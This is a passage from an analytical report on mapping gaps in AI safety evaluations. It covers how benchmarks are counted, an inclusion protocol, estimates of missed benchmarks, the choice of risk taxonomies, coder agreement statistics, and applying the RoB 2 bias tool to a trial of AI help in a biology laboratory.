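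### Questions, benchmarks or papers?

The size of a gap also depends on what is counted. Prandi and colleagues report each category's share of all 194,955 questions and its average share across the six benchmarks. The average gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700. The last column below adds the number of benchmarks with at least one question in the category, taken from their breakdown by benchmark.

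| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark | Benchmarks with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% | 6 of 6 |
| Tendency to deploy capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 0.95% | 12.35% | 1 of 6 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.42% | 0.16% | 5 of 6 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% | 2 of 6 |

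The tendency to deploy capabilities harmfully looks 13 times more prominent when each benchmark counts equally. The whole 12.35% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where 1,852 of the 2,500 questions, or 74%, have this label. The other five benchmarks have none, and 74% divided by six is about 12.35%. (The overall count is 1,857 and the breakdown gives 1,852, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

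Prandi and colleagues take the figure to mean that the few benchmarks that test for this risk give it high priority. A labelling error seems more likely. Humanity's Last Exam is an academic exam, and it's hard to see how three quarters of it could test whether a model tends to do harm. Exactly 1,852 of its questions also have the hallucination label, so the language model may well have given both labels to the same block of questions. With equal weighting, a mistake in one small benchmark can produce 12% of the result.

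Counting benchmarks reverses the order of two categories. Misalignment appears in five benchmarks and harmful deployment in one. But nearly all the misalignment questions are in MMLU, where most of them test knowledge of ethical theories. The other four benchmarks have 16 misalignment questions in total.

The number of questions is also uncertain. The MMLU exam has just under 16,000 questions, but the standard download also contains 99,842 practice questions, collected from other datasets for training models. Prandi and colleagues' MMLU total of 115,700 matches the two combined. If they did include the practice questions, about half of their corpus consists of questions that the benchmark's makers never meant as test items. Without these, bias would make up at least 57% of the corpus and hallucination at most 36%, reversing the published order.

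The choice of unit also affects how quickly a gap seems to close. Suppose the team had added a single benchmark with 1,000 questions about biological weapons. The number of questions on weapons would rise from 17 to 1,017, which is still only 0.5% of the corpus. The average share of weapons questions per benchmark would rise from almost nothing to about 14%. A regulator might conclude from the share of the corpus that the gap was as wide as ever, and from the average per benchmark that it had mostly closed.

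The most useful unit for a gap map is probably the evaluation, such as one benchmark, one red-teaming exercise or one trial. Someone deciding what to fund next will choose between evaluations, not individual questions. The map's makers can still record the number of questions as a filter. Papers are a poor unit because one evaluation may produce several. Runs are worse because popular tests would dominate the map. Yu and colleagues reproduce results for 20 models from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Counting runs would give this one benchmark 20 entries.

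Map makers also need a rule for when an evaluation belongs in a row. A simple rule is to include it only if its creators or other users have reported a separate result for that risk. MMLU's 16 stray questions about weapons would then not count as a weapons test. AIR-Bench has separate refusal rates for self-harm, hate and other categories, so it would appear in several rows but only once in the total.

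### A model inclusion protocol

The protocol below adapts the Campbell guidance from White and colleagues to AI safety evaluations. After publishing it, a team would record any change with a date and a reason.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| What qualifies | Include a benchmark, red-teaming exercise or human trial if it measures whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a harm in the map's rows, and if someone has reported a separate result for that harm. |
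| General tests | Exclude tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding unless their creators or a developer's safety report used them as evidence about a listed harm. |
| Unit | Make one entry per evaluation and attach every paper or report about it. |
| Dates | Set no earliest date. Publish the last day of the search. |
| Languages | Search in English and Chinese at least. List records that nobody on the team can read, and don't count them as exclusions. |
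| Grey literature | Search preprints, developers' system cards and institute reports. Include an evaluation if the document explains what the testers measured and how. List the others separately. |
| Duplicates | Merge different reports and minor versions of the same evaluation. |
| Derived benchmarks | Give translations and substantial extensions their own entries, with a link to the original. |
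| Older evaluations | Include them even if nobody has run them on a current model. Record the newest model tested. |
| Screening | Have two people screen every record independently and a third settle disagreements. |
| Exclusions | Publish every record rejected after a full reading, with the reason. |

The rule on general tests is the most likely to cause arguments, because almost any ability could help someone do harm. A team that judges relevance case by case can end up with a corpus like that of Bench-2-CoP, which includes Humanity's Last Exam but not SecureBio. Basing the decision on how people have used a test makes this less likely. SecureBio would be included, but SWE-bench would be included only if, for example, a developer's safety report had used it as evidence about AI research ability. Solanke's catalogue includes PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out the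 later stages of training a model. It would belong in the row for AI research, though it appeared only in 2026, too late for Prandi and colleagues to include.

Grey literature matters more in AI safety evaluation than in most fields. At least 46 of Solanke's 195 benchmarks exist only as preprints. Counting only peer-reviewed work would exclude them, including AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that is one of the field's best-known tests and whose paper has more than 2,600 citations.

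System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, should be treated as sources rather than entries, because one card may describe a dozen evaluations and the same evaluation may appear in the cards for ten successive models. Cards often leave out details, so each filter should have a "not reported" option, as White and colleagues advise, so that coders don't have to guess.

Derived benchmarks are common in Yu and colleagues' list. It includes BBQ along with Korean and Chinese versions (KoBBQ and CBBQ), and CrowS-Pairs along with a French version. Merging each family into one entry would hide that someone had tested for bias in Korean, while counting every version as an unrelated benchmark would make research on bias look more varied than it is. If each version has its own entry with a link to the original, readers can count them together or separately. The list also has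 two entries called UnQover, with different references and partly different codes. These may be two papers about one benchmark, in which case the rule on duplicates would apply.

The map should include evaluations that nobody has run on a current model, because its purpose is to record which tests exist. A rule that excluded evaluations on similar grounds emptied the video column in the Google DeepMind inventory. Since old results are weak evidence about today's systems, a filter for the newest model tested would let readers hide old evaluations without removing them from the map. The team should define "current" in the protocol, perhaps as any model released in the 12 months before the search ended.

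White and colleagues suggest making a map in stages, starting with the easiest material. A team could first merge the lists from Yu and colleagues, Solanke, and Röttger and colleagues, remove duplicates, and screen everything under the new rules. The lists contain many borderline cases, so this would be a useful test of the protocol. If the two screeners often disagree about those cases, the team can rewrite the rules before starting a search that may return thousands of records.

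### When can a team stop looking?

Yu and colleagues stopped coding once they had found no new themes in another 50 benchmarks. That result is weak evidence about the rare items that a gap map has to count.

Suppose the 50 were a random sample of the field. The sample would miss a type of benchmark that made up 6% of the field only about 5% of the time, but it would miss a type that made up 1% about 60% of the time. In a field of 1,000 benchmarks, 1% is ten benchmarks, enough to make an empty cell fairly full.

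What counts as new is also a problem. Yu and colleagues tracked themes that included how benchmarks specify risks, choose metrics and justify their validity. A benchmark for a neglected danger might use ordinary prompts and an ordinary pass/fail score, so the coders could reasonably decide that it added no new theme, even though it would be the week's most important find for a map.

The makers of a map should code every evaluation that passes screening. If there are too many, they can code a random sample and publish the result as a sample, but they shouldn't describe its empty cells as gaps.

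### Estimating what the search missed

Even a thorough search misses some evaluations, but a team can estimate how many. Ecologists do the same for fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching another batch. If a quarter of the later batch have marks, the marked fish were probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

Two lists of benchmarks can be used in the same way. Suppose one list has *n*₁ entries, the other has *n*₂, and *m* entries appear in both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears in the first should roughly equal the share of the whole field that the first list contains. With *N* for the size of the field:

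*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Yu and colleagues list 210 benchmarks and Solanke lists 195. If 80 were in both (an invented figure), the estimate would be 210 × 195 / 80, or about 512. The two lists together would contain 325 different benchmarks, so about 187 would be missing from both. Chance alone would put the 95% range at roughly 440 to 580. The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

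| Assumed overlap | Estimated field | Found by either list | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,024 | 365 | 659 |
| 80 | 512 | 325 | 187 |
| 120 | 341 | 285 | 56 |
| 160 | 256 | 245 | 11 |

Both teams have released their lists, so anyone could count the real overlap by matching names. Solanke's paper names 24 of the catalogue's benchmarks, which allows a rough estimate. Seven of them, including AdvBench and ToxiGen, are in Yu and colleagues' list under the same name, and two more seem to be there under their authors' names. If those 24 were typical, the real overlap would be about 57 to 73 benchmarks, and the field would contain roughly 560 to 720.

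However, ten of the 24 date from 2026, and none of them is in Yu and colleagues' list, which seems to end earlier. Without them, seven to nine of the remaining 14 match, and the estimate falls to between 330 and 420. Fourteen examples that an author picked to illustrate a paper can't give a reliable estimate, but the size of the drop shows why the two lists must cover the same period before anyone applies the formula.

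The two lists must also cover the same subject. C2SaferRust is unlikely to appear in a catalogue that defines safety more narrowly. Entries that only one team would accept reduce the overlap and make the field look larger than it is. Screening both lists under one protocol before comparing them would prevent this.

Fame pushes the estimate the other way, and it is harder to correct for. The formula works only if being in one list makes a benchmark no more likely to be in the other, but famous benchmarks tend to end up in both. Suppose a field has 1,000 benchmarks, of which 100 are famous, and each team finds 90 of the famous ones. One team also finds 120 of the 900 obscure ones, making 210 in total, and the other finds 105, making 195. If the teams search independently within each group, the lists should share about 81 famous benchmarks and 14 obscure ones, or 95 in all. The formula then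 gives 210 × 195 / 95, or about 431, less than half the true number. The large overlap makes the search look much more complete than it is, because the teams found nearly all the famous benchmarks but missed most of the obscure ones.

Estimating the two groups separately solves the problem in this example. The estimates are 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 for the famous benchmarks and 120 × 105 / 14 = 900 for the obscure ones, which add up to the correct total. With real lists, a team could group benchmarks by number of citations, which Solanke's catalogue is set up to record. The correction would be less exact, since some obscure benchmarks are still easier to find than others. Treating the result as a minimum is safer, provided the lists match in period and scope.

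The formula can't produce an estimate for a cell that is empty in both lists, because it would require dividing zero by zero. A total of 187 missing benchmarks might include a dozen on self-replication or none. For each empty cell that matters to a funder, the team would have to run a separate search for that risk and ask the people who work on it what is missing from the map.

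## What should the rows and columns be, and do coders agree on what goes where?

After the search, the team has to put each evaluation in a cell, and this step can also create or hide gaps. For example, WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, has questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It would fill one row if the rows came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks that puts weapons and cyberattacks in one category, but two if they came from the EU's Code of Practice, which lists them as separate capabilities.

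### Three possible sets of rows

Under the Campbell guidance, teams should adopt a widely accepted typology if one exists, but AI safety has dozens of competing ones. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects documents that classify AI risks, and by March 2026 it included 74, which list 1,725 risks in total. Writers often use the same word for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

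To turn these into one list, the group used best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. As Dixon-Woods (2011) explains in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, reviewers choose an existing model that seems to suit the question, sort the evidence into its categories, and then revise the categories where the evidence doesn't fit. This is faster than deriving categories from scratch.

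Slattery and colleagues started from a broad, highly cited 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious use. They sorted risks from the collected documents into these areas. The most common risks that didn't fit were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers or weak regulation. The group added or rewrote categories and sorted again until the categories covered all the relevant risks. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. It covers 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%), and the rest lacked detail or didn't meet the group's definition of a risk.

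The MIT list comes from writing about risks rather than from existing tests, so it can have rows for dangers that nobody has tested for. Only 3% of the documents cover the welfare of AI systems, and 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting, but each topic has its own subdomain, whose row will stay empty if nobody has built a test for it.

Starting from the 2022 taxonomy has a drawback, because Weidinger was first author on both that taxonomy and the DeepMind inventory. If a new map with MIT's rows found the same gaps as the inventory, the agreement might come partly from the shared categories.

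The subdomains also overlap. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, but *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, describes the same subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive. Weapons development appears in the definitions of two subdomains, one about people who misuse AI and one about dangerous capabilities in the AI itself. WMDP could go in either because it measures what a model knows, regardless of who uses it.

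Some subdomains, such as governance failure and competition between developers, describe companies and governments. No test of an AI model could fill these rows, and a map should grey them out so that readers don't mistake them for gaps.

The risk categories in AIR 2024 come from rules instead of research. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes extracting them from eight government regulations in the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. They are arranged in four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Hate speech, for instance, is a third-level category, and the fourth level has separate entries for hate speech about age, gender and occupation.

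The benchmark built on AIR 2024 tests all 314 categories the same way, by asking a model to do something risky and checking whether it refuses. Because every category fits this format, the list probably includes few things a model might do unasked, such as disabling the system that monitors it. The list also covers only what regulators and companies had thought to restrict by 2024.

The Code of Practice lists sources of risk rather than harms, and the law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the list is not exhaustive. None of the 22 entries that Prandi and colleagues took from it is about toxic content or leaks of personal data. Some entries, such as using tools or processing images, are ordinary abilities of current models, so their rows would include many tests that have little to do with safety.

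| Taxonomy | Built from | Size | What the categories name | Weak spots for a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 74 documents that classify AI risks | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Mostly harms and hazards | Overlapping rows, and some that no model test could fill |
| AIR 2024 | 8 regulations and 16 company policies | 4, 16, 45 or 314 categories | Mostly uses that rules restrict | Probably little on what a model does unprompted |
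| EU Code of Practice | Work of expert groups under the AI Act | 13 capabilities, 9 propensities | What a model can do or tends to do | No row for privacy or toxic content |

MIT's list is probably the best starting point for a map of safety evaluations, because it covers both what people do with AI and what a system does on its own. Its size is also close to what the Campbell guidance recommends. It would still need a written rule for classifying tests like WMDP.

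### How many rows?

The number of rows largely determines how many gaps a map shows. Suppose 200 evaluations each land at random in a grid of *k* cells, with AIR 2024's categories as rows and three ways of testing as columns. The chance that a particular cell stays empty is (1 − 1/*k*)²⁰⁰.

| Rows | Cells | Expected empty cells | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 48 | 1 | 1% |
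| 45 | 135 | 31 | 23% |
| 314 | 942 | 762 | 81% |

The evaluations in this example fell at random, so the empty cells are not evidence of neglect. With 314 rows, at least 742 cells would be empty wherever the evaluations landed. Real evaluations cluster around popular topics, which leaves even more cells empty.

Zeng and colleagues compared three safety benchmarks with the 45 third-level categories and found that SALAD-Bench covered 32, HEx-PHI 23 and HarmBench 12. They report that 21 of the 45 categories have one benchmark or none. None of the three covers discrimination against people with protected characteristics, but BBQ, which already existed and was not included, covers nine such characteristics. Although SALAD-Bench combines eight earlier benchmarks, three benchmarks are too few to show that any category's row in a gap map should be empty.

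Broad rows hide gaps. Suppose three trials have measured whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and none has measured whether it helps them carry out cyberattacks. MIT's category combines the two, so a row based on it would show three trials and no gap.

Saeri and colleagues used the MIT subdomains to record which AI risks 200 large companies acknowledge in public. "Weapons & cyberattacks" was among the five risks acknowledged most often, while almost no companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Most of the companies in the first group were presumably worried about ordinary hacking, but because the category combines weapons with cyberattacks, it doesn't show how many mentioned weapons.

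The safest approach is to code evaluations in fine categories and display broad ones. Readers can combine fine categories themselves, but splitting a broad one means going back to every evaluation in it. A team using MIT's list should therefore at least separate weapons from cyberattacks, and preferably also separate biological weapons from other weapons.

### What about the columns?

Benchmarks, red-teaming and human trials are useful columns because nearly everyone in the field knows the terms. Li and colleagues use a more detailed alternative, sorting their 40 agent benchmarks on six scales. One is how realistic the test environment is, from recorded logs to live websites. Another is where the pressure to misbehave comes from, such as a malicious user, a hidden instruction in an email, or a target that the agent can meet only by breaking a rule.

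These distinctions are useful, but most would work better as filters than as columns. On the realism scale, for example, 34 of the 40 benchmarks fall in one of the five categories, so a map would have one crowded column and four sparse ones. The MIT repository's other taxonomy would also work better as a filter. It classifies harms by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they occur before or after release.

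### How manipulation came out as 88.2% covered

Even with good rows, a loose rule about what belongs in them can make an almost empty row look full. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code of Practice singles out four risks for particular attention. They are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code doesn't link these four to its lists of capabilities and propensities, so Prandi and colleagues had their own experts decide which entries could contribute to each risk. They then added up the questions under those entries. For harmful manipulation, the sum was:

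| Entry | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Process multiple modalities (such as text and images) | 9,502 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Total | 171,846 |

The total is 88.2% of the 194,955 questions in the corpus, by far the highest figure for any of the four risks.

Most of the hallucination questions come from the MMLU exam, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Hallucination has some connection to manipulation, since a false statement can mislead people, but getting the date of a treaty wrong on an exam isn't manipulation. The case for including the multimodality questions is even weaker. Prandi and colleagues themselves call that count "highly misleading" because most of the questions only describe something visual in words, yet all 9,502 are in the total.

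Excluding the questions on hallucination, bias and multimodality leaves 1,455, or about 0.7% of the corpus. Also excluding the 813 misalignment questions, which are mostly about ethical theories, leaves 642, or 0.3%.

The 88.2% isn't strictly a share of questions, either. One question can have several labels, and the corpus has more propensity labels (200,788) than questions, so adding the five counts can count a question more than once. Under the experts' mapping, the true share could be anywhere from 53.7%, if all the labels in the other four counts were on hallucination questions, to 88.2%, if no question was counted twice.

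The counts for the other three risks also shrink when they include only the entries closest to each risk, as the right-hand columns below show. For loss of control, those entries are autonomy, self-reasoning, power-seeking, evading oversight, self-replication and AI research.

| Risk | Published count | Share of corpus | Closest entries only | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | 0.33% |
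| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | 0.01% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | 0.02% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 | 0.02% |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that manipulation is covered extensively and the other three risks hardly at all. On the stricter count, however, all four rows are nearly empty. A regulator who relied on the published figures might decide that manipulation needs no more tests.

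Li and colleagues use a rule that would have prevented this. They mark a risk as primary for a benchmark only if measuring it is one of the benchmark's explicit aims, and as secondary if some test cases touch on it. A map could show primary entries as solid bubbles and secondary ones as hollow, and count a cell as filled only if it contained a solid bubble.

### What if the field hasn't agreed on the outcomes?

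A more basic objection is that AI safety isn't ready for a map, because researchers haven't settled which outcomes matter. Doctors broadly agree that survival and pain are worth measuring, but some AI safety researchers care most about discrimination today and others about losing control of future systems. The documents in the MIT repository support the objection, since on average they cover only eight of its 24 subdomains.

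Mapmakers don't have to settle this argument, because they can code the same evaluations under several taxonomies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a database that does this for reports of harm from AI. It classifies each incident by MIT domain, subdomain, cause, severity, and risk level under the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with MIT researchers to do something similar for more than 950 laws, standards and other documents on AI governance. A regulator could then browse the map by the EU's categories and a researcher by MIT's, and both would see the same evaluations. This takes more coding, because each taxonomy needs its own instructions and its own check that coders agree.

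Publishing a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, takes less work. Prandi and colleagues' link between the Code's 22 entries and its four main risks is a kind of crosswalk, though a poor one. Because they published it, anyone can redo the sum with different choices. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a guide to AI risks and tools, cites a standard format for crosswalks, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, which lets people record whether two categories match exactly or only partly. Partial matches are a serious limitation, because a crosswalk can merge the Code's separate entries for weapons and hacking into MIT's combined subdomain but can't split that subdomain back into the two entries.

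The map should also have an "unclassified" row. Slattery and colleagues couldn't place 219 of their 1,725 risks, and any team that sorts real evaluations will find some that don't fit. If coders must choose an existing category, as the models in the incident tracker had to, they will put an unfamiliar kind of test in the nearest row, where readers won't notice it. An unclassified row keeps such tests visible, and several similar entries there would be a good reason to add a category.

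These measures make a map possible without agreement on what matters, but a funder can't use them to decide which empty rows to fill first. Expert ratings could help. Saeri and colleagues compare companies' statements with the judgements of 272 experts, who rated the same 24 risks for severity. The experts expected the worst harms by 2030 to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Competitive dynamics and concentration of power depend on how companies and states behave, so researchers would struggle to build a model test for them even if they fully agreed on what matters.

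### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Even with fixed categories, two coders may sort the same evaluation differently. For example, two people who each read 100 benchmarks may disagree about which ones belong in a row for cyberattacks. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often the coders would agree by chance.

| | Coder B: cyberattacks | Coder B: something else | Total |
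|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: cyberattacks | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: something else | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But each coder puts only 10% of the benchmarks in the row, so two people sorting at random at those rates would agree on 82%. They would both choose cyberattacks 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both choose something else 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

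*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

In this example, each coder's map would have ten benchmarks in the cyberattack row, but only five of them would be in both maps.

### Why a high kappa says little about empty rows

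Prandi and colleagues checked their coding by comparing labels from three language models with experts' hand labels for 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and then labelled the whole corpus.

Those are good scores, but they mostly reflect common categories such as hallucination and bias. The model found only 17 weapons questions in the corpus of 194,955. At that rate, there is roughly a one in twenty chance that the experts saw even one in their sample of 597 (597 × 17 / 194,955 ≈ 0.05). For the three capabilities with no questions, the sample probably had nothing to test the model on.

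Even if the experts found no weapons questions in the sample, the corpus could still contain as many as roughly 1,000. When a random sample of *n* items contains no examples of something, its true share could, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 3/597, or 0.5%. This limit is approximate because the team took at least 30 questions from each benchmark instead of sampling purely at random. The validation therefore can't distinguish a corpus with 17 weapons questions from one with several hundred.

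Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold "even with a significant margin of error". They are probably right about self-replication, but only because it's hard to imagine questions about it in an exam like MMLU. The weapons figure is less certain, because MMLU includes virology and chemistry, and it isn't obvious when a question about a dangerous virus becomes a question about weapons.

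With a larger random sample, the experts would have to label about 34,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including even one weapons question at the reported rate. It would take far less work to search the corpus for words such as "toxin", "pathogen" and "uranium", have experts read the results, and count how many weapons questions the model had missed.

A single overall score can also hide a large error in one category. For example, the model gave the harmful-deployment label to 74% of Humanity's Last Exam, probably wrongly. The validation sample includes 30 questions from that exam, so about 22 of them would have the label. If the experts rejected all 22, the model would have been wrong about nearly everything in that category, but on less than 4% of the sample. Reporting agreement for each category would show whether this happened.

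More than one expert labelled about 120 of the questions, but the main text doesn't report how often they agreed. The question counts also vary between tables, with 104,640 hallucination questions in one and 106,680 in another.

### Do people agree when they use these categories?

Slattery and colleagues had a single reviewer code each risk, and they have not formally tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. The best evidence so far comes from Saeri and colleagues, whose coders independently read a sample of 500 passages from company documents. Pairs of human coders agreed on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk with kappas ranging from 0.43 to 0.72.

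Saeri and colleagues also measured whether coders chose the same risks from the list of 24. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of risks that both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks discrimination and privacy and the other picks discrimination and fraud, they share one risk out of three, and the similarity is 0.33. The averages for pairs of humans ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so on average roughly a third to a half of the risks that a pair chose were chosen by only one coder.

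Evaluations may be easier to sort than companies' writing about risk, which is often vague, because a benchmark's makers usually say what they are trying to measure. Still, a team using the same 24 categories should expect plenty of disagreement and allow time to resolve it.

The language model in that study agreed with the humans at least as well as they agreed with each other, with similarities of 0.51 to 0.76. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate the work, but it doesn't mean that the model was more accurate, because there may be no settled answer where the humans are unsure.

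Broader categories seem to be easier to apply. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort harms reported in the news into MIT's seven domains and compared the results with 300 hand-labelled examples. The model's F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each domain, was 0.90. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of correct labels that it found, and 1 is perfect. The materials and measures are too different for a direct comparison with Saeri and colleagues, but narrow rows probably make coding less reliable as well as creating empty cells.

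The incident tracker's pilot study found lower agreement on questions of degree. Two experts classified the same ten incidents, and their agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Ten incidents are too few for precise figures, but a map's makers should be cautious about adding a severity rating to each cell.

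### Errors that fill empty cells

Language models can reach high agreement figures without checking much. Li and colleagues warn that the 99.1% agreement in their audit "likely overstates reliability" because the models could see the first author's answers. A model could have scored 100% by approving all 450 decisions without reading them.

For MIT's map of AI governance documents, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used one of the models to record which of the 24 subdomains each document covers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to record too much coverage when a document contains governance-related language. "Governance failure", which means weak or outdated regulation, came out as one of the most covered risks, and CSET's summary of the pilot lists it first. One version of the *AI Governance Map*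 rejects that finding because the model did not interpret the category well enough, probably because almost every law about AI mentions governance.

Over-attribution is especially harmful in a gap map because it fills cells that should be empty. If a coder wrongly adds 1% of 1,000 evaluations to a row where no real tests exist, the row shows ten entries and no longer looks like a gap. Ten wrong entries would hardly matter in a row that already had 200.

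A minimum standard for coverage helps. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses the MIT data, explains that the project scored coverage from 1 to 3. A document has good coverage of a risk only if it refers to the risk clearly and specifically and describes it in at least several sentences. The inclusion protocol's rule about separately reported results sets a minimum standard for safety evaluations.

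A team that counts evaluations instead of questions can also avoid relying on a language model. If each evaluation takes 15 minutes to code, two people can each code the same 500 independently in a combined 250 hours. For each row, they should publish how many evaluations both coders put there and how many only one did. For nearly empty rows, a third person should search the rest of the map for evaluations that belong there but that both coders may have put elsewhere. If a language model is also used, it should code without access to the humans' answers, and a person should check every entry it adds to a nearly empty row.

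## How can the quality of a safety evaluation be graded?

After placing evaluations in the map's cells, its makers have to decide how far to trust each one. Medical reviewers have two standard tools for this. RoB 2 rates the risk of bias in one result from a randomised trial, and GRADE rates how certain the answer to a question is, given all the studies that address it. Reviewers can use both tools unchanged on some safety evaluations, but most are benchmarks, which RoB 2 doesn't fit.

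People often use the word "quality" for bias, certainty and completeness of reporting, although a study can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on questions from the chatbot's own training data and says so in a thorough report. The reporting is complete, but the score is biased. A careful trial with twelve participants may be unbiased, but its result is very uncertain because chance has so much influence. If a team runs a sound study but describes it in two paragraphs, the result may be right, but readers can't check it.

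*RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the tool of the same name, avoids the word "quality", arguing that it is poorly defined and can include things that don't bias a result, such as whether the researchers calculated a sample size.

### The five domains of RoB 2

RoB 2 divides the possible biases in a trial into five domains. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains these domains for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research.

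The randomisation domain covers how a trial assigns people to groups. Chance alone should decide each assignment, and nobody should be able to predict the next one. If a recruiter holds a sealed envelope up to the light and sees that the next patient will get the new drug, they may turn away someone who looks too ill for it.

Deviations from the intended treatment can happen after that. For example, patients who know that they are in the control group may feel unlucky and get the new drug elsewhere. Assessors also check for an intention-to-treat analysis, in which the researchers keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they got. Leaving out people who stopped treatment can bias the result, because those who carry on tend to differ from those who stop.

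Even a small amount of missing outcome data can matter. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug, researchers lose touch with 100 of them, and 18 of the other 900 (2%) die. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true death rate is 3.8%. Higgins and colleagues therefore reject any fixed threshold for how much missing data is acceptable.

Outcome measurements are most vulnerable to bias when they involve judgement. A surgeon can hardly misjudge whether a patient is alive, but may well overrate how much the patient has improved.

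The last domain is selection of the reported result. If a team measures pain on several scales and publishes only the most favourable result, the published figure is biased even if every measurement was accurate. The best protection is for the team to finalise its analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knows which group is which.

In each domain, assessors answer mostly factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", which the assessors can override if they give a reason. The overall rating is normally that of the worst of the five domains, but "some concerns" in several domains can also make it "high risk". The rating applies to one result, not to the whole trial.

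### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

RoB 2 can be applied without changes to the safety evaluation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group had access to the internet, and the other had access to both the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

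The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A RoB 2 appraisal of that result might look like this:

| Domain | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | An independent statistician allocated people using a public source of random numbers. The groups were similar at the start. | Low |
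| Deviations | Participants knew their group. Four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed no conclusions. | Low, or some concerns on a strict view |
| Missing data | Twelve people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. They stayed in the analysis as non-completers. | Low |
| Measurement | Staff who didn't know the groups assessed samples from both, mixed together. | Low |
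| Selection | The team registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before learning who was in which group. | Low |

After the trial, the team cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, and it replaced the planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded. These late changes are fairly harmless because the people making them didn't know which group would benefit, though they would look suspicious in most studies.

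Other results from the same trial deserve worse ratings. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But this analysis drops 25 people, which Higgins and colleagues warn against. With everyone included, the figures are 68.8% and 55.3%, and the difference is just short of significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it raises some concerns about selection.

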